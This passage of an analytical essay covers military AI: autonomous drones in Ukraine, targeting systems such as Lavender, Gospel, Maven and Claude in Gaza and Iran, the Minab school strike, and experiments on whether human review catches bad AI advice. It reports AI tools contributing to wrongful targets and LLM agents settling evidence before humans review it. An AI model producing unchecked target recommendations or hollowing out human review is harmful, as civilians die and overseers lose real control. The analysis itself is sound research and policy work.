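Wreckage is good evidence of what a drone could do. Investigators can establish that it had no radio, that its computer could process video and that its software recognised certain objects. To show what it did in a particular attack, they would need the mission file, which gives the search area and permitted targets, and a log of what the software detected before impact. An intact module might hold both, but the explosion often destroys that evidence. Investigators therefore learn most from drones that failed to explode and so killed nobody.

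Witnesses can fill some of the gaps, since an operator knows whether anyone marked a target and a commander knows what the orders were. But the people who know most about these strikes belong to armies, ministries and companies with reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. If a drone has no data link, even its crew may not know what it attacked. Small Wars Journal notes that such a strike may leave no operator logs or video feed, which makes violations of the law of war harder to prove and easier to deny.

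A second drone can film the result, as Ukraine's did in 2024 by Kokhanovskyy's account, but not how the first one found its target.

These problems also prevent anyone outside the armed forces from saying how often software has chosen the target. Ukraine's defence ministry reports all strikes with AI guidance as one category, which includes drones that only follow a target a pilot has marked. Neither government publishes a count of strikes in search mode. The known cases are also not a representative sample, because police and forensic teams can collect debris from a street in Zaporizhzhia but seldom from a field between two armies. A similar drone might hit a truck there without anyone recording how it found the truck.

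The number of such strikes may be small. In March 2025, Bondar told Nover that her contacts at the front thought they were far from "real killer robots" (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Their view may be out of date, because Russia and Ukraine have both since reportedly used real attacks to test drones that select targets. The public evidence supports a few tests and at least one probable lethal strike, but it cannot show whether there have been a dozen others or several hundred.

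## Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Israel has used decision-support systems to find targets in Gaza, and the United States has used them in Iran. Their use has been far more extensive than any reported use of drones that pick their own targets. In the reported cases a person approved the attack, but how much that person still decided is disputed.

### From raw data to a ranked list

The software has to turn thousands of scattered reports into a list short enough for officers to use. In outline, it works in five stages:

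1. It collects drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted calls, phone locations and entries from older databases.
2. It works out which reports concern the same thing, for example whether a radar contact and a vehicle in a photograph are one truck.
3. It labels each object or person, often with a score for how likely the label is to be right.
4. It drops entries that score below a threshold or appear on a list of protected sites.
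5. It ranks the rest and may suggest a weapon and a unit for each.

Small choices in the ranking rule can change what officers see first. In an invented example, a program multiplies a target's military importance, from 1 to 10, by its confidence in the label:

| Candidate | Last checked | Importance | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters building | Nine years ago | 9 | 0.90 | 8.1 |
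| Missile launcher | An hour ago | 8 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| Radar | Yesterday | 6 | 0.95 | 5.7 |

The headquarters ranks first, although nobody has looked at it for nine years. If engineers halved the confidence of every entry older than five years, the headquarters' score would fall to about 4 and it would rank last. An officer who sees only the ranking can't tell which rule the engineers chose. Real systems are more complicated, and neither Israel nor the United States has published its formulas.

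People influence the target list before the software produces it, by defining what counts as a military target and how high a score an entry needs. Afterwards, analysts check individual entries, lawyers advise and a commander approves the strike. The analyst's check is most useful when it draws on information from outside the database that produced the entry, such as a new satellite picture.

### Lavender and Gospel

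Israel and the United States use systems that do different parts of this work. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, groups Israel's Lavender and Gospel as systems that draw inferences from data, for instance by classifying people or objects. It puts Israel's Fire Factory in another group, with recommendation software that works with the American Maven system.

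| System | Main output |
|---|---|
| Lavender | People whom it rates as likely members of an armed group |
| Gospel | Buildings and other structures to attack |
| Fire Factory | Strike plans, including munitions and schedules |
| Maven Smart System | A shared picture of the battlefield, suggested targets and ways to attack them |

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza and worked with AI in choosing targets.

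They told Abraham that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a fighter for Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned the traits of known members and looked for other people who shared them. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known fighter or changing phones often could raise a person's score. At its peak, the list of people who scored above the threshold had as many as 37,000 names, and lowering the threshold added more.

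The officers said that staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 10 per cent did not belong to an armed group, and that the army then authorised wide use of the list about two weeks into the war. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Even a correct match might not settle whether the law of war allowed an attack, since Hamas also ran Gaza's civil administration. One officer complained that the training data had included civil defence workers.

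Another officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. He thought he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. A separate program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man had entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him. The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. Commanders set that limit, and Lavender could have produced the same list under a much stricter one.

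The Israeli military rejected the account in a written reply, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said the system was "simply a database" that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It added that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives.

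Some of this is compatible with Abraham's account, since a list can officially be a research aid while tired officers treat it as a list of approved targets. The two sides directly contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a fighter. The denial that it does is hard to reconcile with a public talk from February 2023, in which an Israeli colonel who headed an AI centre in military intelligence described a tool that starts from known members of a group and finds other people who resemble them.

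Later reporting supports other parts of the investigation. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, close to the figure Abraham's sources gave. The military acknowledged changing its rules but maintained that it acted lawfully. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. It judged that the tools increase the risk to civilians because they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

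Nobody has published the sample behind the 10 per cent figure or a log of how long reviewers took. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own work and may not be typical. But the sources were describing conduct they had taken part in, so they were in a position to know and are less likely to have invented it.

The facts about Gospel are less disputed, because the military has described it openly. In November 2023 it announced that Gospel was helping it produce targets quickly, with the aim that the machine's recommendation should match the analyst's own identification completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that an AI system had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas the army had once found 50 in a year. The military therefore accepts that software greatly increased its supply of targets, but denies that software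 decides which people are fighters.

### Maven and Claude in Operation Epic Fury

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for possible militant hideouts. Palantir has since turned it into the Maven Smart System, which covers most of the steps from finding a target to planning the attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the system's use in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Klare draws mainly on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at a Palantir conference in March.

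According to Stanley, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data about enemy positions into one display. It also identified which American unit was best placed to hit a target and proposed a direction of attack and a munition. A commander could then choose a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen, using one program instead of eight or nine. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon's AI chief was saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Consulting fewer systems saves time, but it also gives officers fewer chances to notice when two of them disagree.

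The role of Anthropic's Claude is less clear. Klare writes that Claude's developers connected the language model to Maven in late 2024, and that the combined system can generate lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, review damage reports after a strike and draw up new lists within minutes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an even smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents.

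Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Wall Street Journal and Axios reports that American forces also used Claude for intelligence assessments, strike planning and gaming out battlefield situations, hours after the Pentagon had moved to ban its maker. These are all advisory tasks, and none of the accounts describes Claude approving a strike or sending an order to a weapon. However, even a summary can affect a decision if it leaves out a crucial document.

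Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, described the tools in a video briefing on 11 March. He said they sift vast amounts of data "in seconds" so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react". He also said that humans make the final decision to strike. His statement is official evidence about who holds authority, and nobody has produced a case from Iran that contradicts it. It does not specify what information the person saw before deciding, or how long they spent looking at it.

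American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Stanley stated under oath that the military had used AI to "deploy" more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in four days. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that his declaration was authentic. By 8 April the White House was claiming more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets.

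These figures count strikes, and nobody has published how many of the targets were suggested by Maven. Planners had known about many of the targets for years. Former military leaders told Albergotti that Central Command keeps a target list compiled over decades and examined by military lawyers, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Stanley's word "deploy" could mean anything from finding a missile battery to assigning a bomb to a building that analysts had chosen in 2010. He also had an interest in presenting the software as a success.

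*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data on Maven's accuracy that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate dropped below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has changed a good deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its performance in Iran, but the Pentagon has not published newer ones.

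### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, while Iranian officials said at least 175 died.

The evidence that American forces struck the school is strong. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached that conclusion. The newspaper's own analysts found that a precision strike had damaged the school at about the time American missiles were hitting the naval base next door. No other country in the war used Tomahawks. Reuters, which had been the first to report that the United States was probably responsible, published an account of the targeting data, also on 11 March (Ali and Stewart, 2026). The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility,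 although an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the site of the school.

The main cause appears to be an outdated database entry. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, but a fence separated the two by 2016 or 2017, and satellite pictures from 2018 show painted walls and a football pitch. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's findings, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the main entry.

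When the war began, the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school as a military target, and Central Command officers used the agency's data to create the coordinates. Officers are expected to check older data against recent imagery, but the images they used were about seven years old.

Sources disagree about whether AI contributed. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had considered AI models and other data-processing programs as possible causes, but thought new technology was an unlikely cause. They described a human error like the one in 1999, when outdated maps led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Albergotti's sources said the same a week later. In his reconstruction, planners would have chosen the base in advance, and people would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

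Klare writes that someone had added the school to an "AI-generated target list". He attributes this to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, but according to the New York Times account of the preliminary findings, officers created the coordinates from the agency's data. Klare's version is weaker on present evidence, since no other source describes software proposing the school as a target.

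Six months later, officials from the full inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports from the same investigation that work on target lists took minutes, when it had once taken hours. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm reduction teams, which the department had cut, reviewed the site. Many outlets have repeated these findings, but all of the reports rely on Bloomberg's interviews with anonymous officials.

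This does not contradict the officials who spoke in March. People and an old database put the school on the list, but AI may still have contributed, because officers left the checking to software that was not doing it. Palantir told Bloomberg that neither the data in Maven nor "identifying intelligence deficiencies" was its responsibility, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company may be right about its contract, but users apparently thought Maven did identify such deficiencies, and nobody corrected them before the war. This resembles automation bias, except that the officers were relying on the software to warn them of errors rather than following its recommendation.

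Three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts telling officers to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that platform was Maven, some officers overrode warnings from the same system that others blamed for giving none. If it was a separate program, both accounts could be accurate. The difference matters for the remedy, because better software would not help officers who dismiss its alerts.

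Albergotti argues that AI would probably have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new satellite pictures, or just searching the internet, would have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Palantir has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. According to The Decoder, targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. All this is plausible for a program built to look for schools. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that in a simulation in November, several general models often marked this same school as a military target.

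In September an independent UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That standard is lower than a criminal court's, and the finding is not binding. The White House dismissed it. The finding does not depend on whether a person or an AI program proposed the targets, because an attacker has to verify them either way.

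No public record shows whether Maven ranked the school, whether Claude summarised any document about it, or what the last reviewer had on the screen. It is also unknown whether a slower campaign would have saved the school, because more time would have helped only if officers had used it to order a new picture or read the analyst's note from 2019.

### Whether people still made the decision

Critics had raised the general problem a few days before Bloomberg published, at a hearing on military AI held on 16 September 2026 by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, and that targeting may move faster than people can check it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).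 They also said it is hard to tell afterwards whether AI contributed to civilian harm.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a policy institute, a think tank and a university. One of them, Joe Chapa, had worked on AI ethics for the US Air Force, but none represented the Pentagon, Central Command or Palantir. The hearing therefore shows what informed critics think, but adds little first-hand evidence about how officers reviewed targets in Iran.

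Defenders of the software reply that people never gave up the decision. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the air campaign against Iraq in 1991, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". Maven supports the kill chain by that test, because an officer can reject any suggestion and no weapon is launched until someone gives the order. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, recalled that his staff left a lot of information unread because they had too few analysts. A commander who sees more of the evidence might well make better decisions.

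Commanders have also always relied on target lists prepared by others. In 1991, generals approved strikes without reading the intercepts themselves. If this reliance meant losing control, senior officers would have lacked control for the past century.

Critics respond that a person can have the authority to refuse but no practical basis for doing so. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Human Rights Watch also makes a legal argument. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot plead lack of time if it chose a method that leaves reviewers none. This is persuasive for a planned opening attack like the one on Iran, where the United States chose the day, but weaker when troops are under fire.

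Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, answers the comparison with human staff by examining agents that run on large language models and combine data from many sensors. Such an agent decides which sensor to consult next, when it has enough evidence, and how to interpret conflicting reports. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol has reported "a small convoy", the agent decides what the difference means before an officer sees anything. Davidovic concludes that human judgement in that part of the kill chain has no real effect, even if a person approves the strike at the end.

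A human intelligence officer also settles such conflicts, but a commander can ask that officer why, and can punish carelessness. A good record of the agent's steps would reduce this difference. Davidovic's argument also goes beyond what is known about Iran. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone with such agents, and the published descriptions of Maven mostly show people clicking through suggestions.

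In Iran, officers approved the strikes, which supports the defenders' view that humans kept authority. But those who prepared the target list for Minab apparently assumed that somebody or something else had verified it, which supports the critics' concern about checking. Bloomberg's sources blame the pace of the strikes on the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming attack, which Maven made it possible to meet. In Gaza, the critics have the better case if the reported 20-second reviews are typical, because an officer who checks only that the target is a man has left the choice of target to the software. Israeli commanders still chose the threshold, the time for review and the number of civilians they would accept killing.

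### The figures that would settle the question

Three kinds of record would show how much judgement approval involves:

| Record | What is public about Gaza | What is public about Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each target | One anonymous officer's estimate of 20 seconds | Officials' remarks that hours of list work became minutes |
| Share of suggestions that reviewers rejected | Nothing official | Nothing official |
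| Information from outside the system | The military's statement that analysts examine targets independently | Leaks about one site, the school |

The share of suggested targets that reviewers reject would be informative only alongside a later count of mistakes. Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers reject 20, at least 80 errors get through. If they reject 100, they may have caught every error, or they may have rejected 100 good targets and approved all the wrong ones. More generally, a rejection rate near zero would mean either that the list was excellent or that nobody was really checking it. Counting the mistakes requires investigators to go back over strikes that nobody complained about.

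Independent information is probably the most useful of the three. A reviewer could have spent an hour on the Minab entry in the main database and still approved it, because everything there identified the site as military. Looking at a recent photograph would have taken less time and shown the reviewer a playground.

No armed force is known to publish any of these records. The Pentagon has released figures on how many people use Maven, which Human Rights Watch cites as evidence of a surge during the war, but the figures don't cover review. The records may not exist in a usable form. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when journalists and campaigners pressed the United States about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had killed civilians, it answered that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Hehir campaigns against autonomous weapons,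 and she summarizes the answer rather than quoting it directly.

In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress also wrote to ask Hegseth how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran, Albergotti reported. The House and Senate defence bills both contain language meant to force the release of the Minab report, which could at least show what reviewers looked at in one case. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and by early December there was still no news of the report's release.

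## Experiments on whether human approval works as a check

No armed force publishes how many wrong targets its reviewers catch, so researchers have studied human checking in experiments, where they decide in advance which advice is wrong and record what people do with it. People often resist bad advice when they can check it themselves, and seem to rely on it more when they can't. But the tasks were simple, and no experiment tested a complete targeting cell, the team of analysts, officers and lawyers that prepares strikes.

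### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can make people act on a machine's wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as may have happened before the Minab strike. People can also make the opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are.

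A reviewer who approves everything will never reject a good target, and one who refuses everything will never approve a bad one, so an experiment has to measure both mistakes. Each participant first makes a decision alone. The participant then sees advice, which is right in some rounds and wrong in others, and may change the answer. When the advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible results:

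| | Participant switches to the advice | Participant keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Advice is right | Correct use | Undue rejection |

When the advice agrees with the first answer, keeping that answer reveals nothing about trust.

### The nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used this method with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at features such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real ones.

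In most real rounds an adviser then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and in a few rounds there was no advice. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The second five rounds were harder because participants had less time and the features were less visible.

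Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Among those who had an AI adviser, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. Participants switched about three and a half percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and just under two points more often when the AI was described as well tested.

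Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because a person who switches to the right answer has used the advice well. The curve also fits the theory less well than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. They describe the people with the least background in AI as averse to it and those with the most as well calibrated, yet the first group switched more often than the second. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so few were real experts.

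Another result is better evidence that experience helps. Among participants least confident in their ability at the task, accuracy with an AI adviser rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice was often reasonable.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a small course bonus. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 nine-country experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

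To measure mistakes, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture contained enough detail to check the answer.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

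The second row best shows what happens when the machine makes a mistake, because it leaves out the rounds with good advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. By that estimate, cadets followed about one in 12 wrong recommendations, and the public followed nearly one in five. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends on only 20 errors by cadets.

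The figures for undue rejection are much less reliable. Each participant played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, so the expected totals are about 1,560 such rounds from the public and 520 from the cadets. The study analysed 1,592 and 516, close to the full number. The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI's correct advice only confirmed a participant's correct first answer, and a participant who kept that answer rejected nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice is doubtful for the same reason.

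Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and these cadets were much better than the public at recognising the aircraft. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. The statistical model adjusts for some of these differences but not for how hard people tried. In that model, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which makes it less likely that AI lessons alone explain the cadets' result.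 A stronger test would give the training to a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets and compare them with the rest.

Both studies found that people who are better at the task defer to advice less often, and that a description of thorough testing can make them more willing to accept it. The studies do not independently confirm each other, though, because they share two authors, a task and some participants.

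### Strike decisions and shooting decisions

Other researchers have used tasks closer to combat. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross reconstructed the interface of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they report strong evidence of undue rejection, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

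Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

This is important evidence that soldiers don't simply obey software. But willingness to approve a strike is different from the ability to spot a wrong target. A reviewer could be warier of software than of a colleague and still approve most of the software's mistakes. The extra detail made participants as willing to rely on the software as on the officers, which is an improvement only if the software's recommendations are reliable.

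In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wrong information. They showed video clips to 81 trainee officers, who controlled the sight of a simulated gun and had to shoot or hold fire. Labels on the screen imitated those of image-recognition software. Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent had no statistically significant effect on the officers' decisions, even after the researchers blurred the clips.

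The cadets might have done better if they had paid more attention to the right labels. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of a correct decision was about 94 per cent when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but 32 per cent when he held an oddly shaped camera. A correct label did not reliably prevent the mistake. However, only 27 people saw the blurred clips, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

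Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and reversed their identifications when an artificial agent disagreed, even though its disagreements were random. One likely reason for the greater deference is that these participants could see less for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the identification uncertain, while the Australians described their scenarios as fairly straightforward. People in the nine-country experiment also switched more in the harder rounds, which fits this explanation.

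Most evidence from more senior officers concerns their attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. In *Trust but verify* (2024), he reported that American service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major rival. These doubts don't show how the same people would respond to a wrong target late in a shift.

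None of these results isolates the effect of time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn cut the time from ten seconds to seven in the harder rounds, but they also hid more of the aircraft in those rounds. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their count of mistakes.

### What careful review costs

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 20 per cent of the errors approves 80 wrong targets, and one who catches 80 per cent approves 20. Suppose also that the weaker review takes 20 seconds per target and the stronger one takes 20 minutes. One Israeli officer reported 20-second reviews in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

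| Review | Staff time | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds for every target | 5.6 hours | 20 | 80 |
| 20 minutes for every target | 333 hours | 80 | 20 |
| 20 minutes for the riskiest 200, 20 seconds for the rest | 71 hours | 56 | 44 |

One person could finish the quick review in a single shift. To finish the careful one within a day, a headquarters would need 14 people working round the clock, or 42 working eight-hour shifts. Ten reviewers working 12 hours each could spend about seven minutes on each target. If better software doubled the number of recommendations, they would have about three and a half minutes. The headquarters may also need the same analysts to find new targets or assess damage from earlier strikes.

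The last row assumes that the riskiest 200 targets contain 60 of the errors. Compared with the quick review, this mixed approach takes about 1.8 extra hours for each additional error caught, while careful review of every target takes 5.5. But the mixed approach works only if the staff know which targets are risky. Sorting by the age of the last photograph would have sent the school in Minab to careful review, but sorting by the software's confidence might not have.

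Review can also reject sound recommendations. If the careful reviewer wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the 900 sound ones, the force would lose 45 of them. Commanders under pressure will notice those losses sooner than the errors that review prevented. None of the experiments measured how the share of errors caught rises with review time, so the link between 20 minutes of review and catching 80 per cent of errors is an assumption.

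### From an online task to a targeting cell

The cadets identified each aircraft before they saw any advice, but a reviewer who opens a list of recommended targets sees the software's answer first and may look mainly for reasons to confirm it. The cadets' results therefore cannot be used in this calculation to conclude that trained officers would approve only eight of the 100 wrong targets.

Israeli procedure could reduce this problem. An article in the journal JUSTICE describes rules that require a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. The military wants Gospel's recommendation to match the analyst's, but a match is strong evidence only if the analyst worked without seeing Gospel's answer.

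The advice in the experiments was also wrong unusually often, in about half the rounds. A useful targeting system would be right much more often, which could make its reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier research review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The cadets' low error rate may therefore understate how often people would err on long shifts with a system that is nearly always right.

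The easier aircraft pictures contained the information needed to answer correctly, but a target file may lack it, as the Minab case showed. The aircraft experiments also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice, so they cannot show whether staff notice when a system fails to warn them.

Officers may check more carefully when they know that people will die, and the Israeli participants' caution about collateral damage suggests that they would. But real operations also bring fear, fatigue and pressure from superiors, which could make their checks worse. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He gave them permission to shoot, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers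 were wounded. No AI was involved, so his account shows that people can also choose the wrong target without it.

Colleagues may fail to catch each other's mistakes when they rely on the same evidence. Two reviewers who each miss 20 of the 100 errors would both miss only about four if their mistakes were unrelated, but they could miss the same 20 if both rely on one photograph. The Patriot crews of 2003 reportedly reinforced one another's mistake in a similar way. Legal advisers add legal knowledge and can challenge the expected harm to civilians, but they usually depend on someone else to identify the target. The experiments tested people alone, so they did not measure the effects of a team's help or pressure.

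### Whether training and design are enough

Supporters of human review can reasonably argue that these problems can be solved in practice. The cadets resisted most bad advice and considered how well the adviser had been tested. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that the best designs make users think critically and verify the answer independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A targeting program could hide its recommendation until the analyst has made an identification, then show the date and source of each piece of evidence. This would recreate the conditions in which people did fairly well in the experiments.

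Critics reply that armed forces buy the software largely for speed, and that speed removes those conditions. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, warn that time pressure and complexity may make oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". The legal study *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* examines how speed, cognitive bias and system errors can together distort oversight. Kahn and colleagues accept part of this argument, acknowledging that if staff have standing orders to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the outcome could be bad even if no individual is prone to automation bias.

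Shereshevsky has a different worry, which would remain even if reviewers caught every mistake. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armed forces often leave lawful targets alone out of conscience, because a strike would not help them, or because they cannot find and hit them all. In his example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while software finds 50 in a day. A reviewer who checks only legality would approve them all, so destruction could increase enormously without any wrongful approvals. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and offers no experimental support. To limit that destruction, someone would have to decide how many lawful targets are worth attacking, in addition to checking that each one is lawful.

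The experiments give good reason to doubt that trained people inevitably defer to a machine when it makes errors. They are much weaker evidence about reviewers who have seconds per target and no other source of information, and the critics' case is stronger there. An armed force could test its own staff in exercises run at a realistic pace, with the usual lawyers and commanders present, by adding targets it knows to be wrong to the lists and counting how many are approved.

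## Language models in simulated wars

In the experiments on human review, participants judged one aircraft or one strike at a time. A commander might also ask a language model whether to threaten an enemy, attack or back down. Researchers have tested what models would recommend by putting them in charge of imaginary countries or asking them to advise real ones. These tests are not evidence that any armed force has put a model in command.

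### Eight countries and fourteen days

In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. Matthew Strohmeyer, an Air Force colonel on the team, thought the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term". *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites these tests as background to its own war game, which had no human players.

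Eight copies of the same model each ran a country with a colour for a name. The researchers gave each copy its country's history and goals, some of which conflicted, and told it that its actions would have real-world consequences. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day:

1. Each copy read a summary of the world and wrote a short private assessment.
2. It chose up to three actions from a menu of 27, which ran from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and could also send messages.
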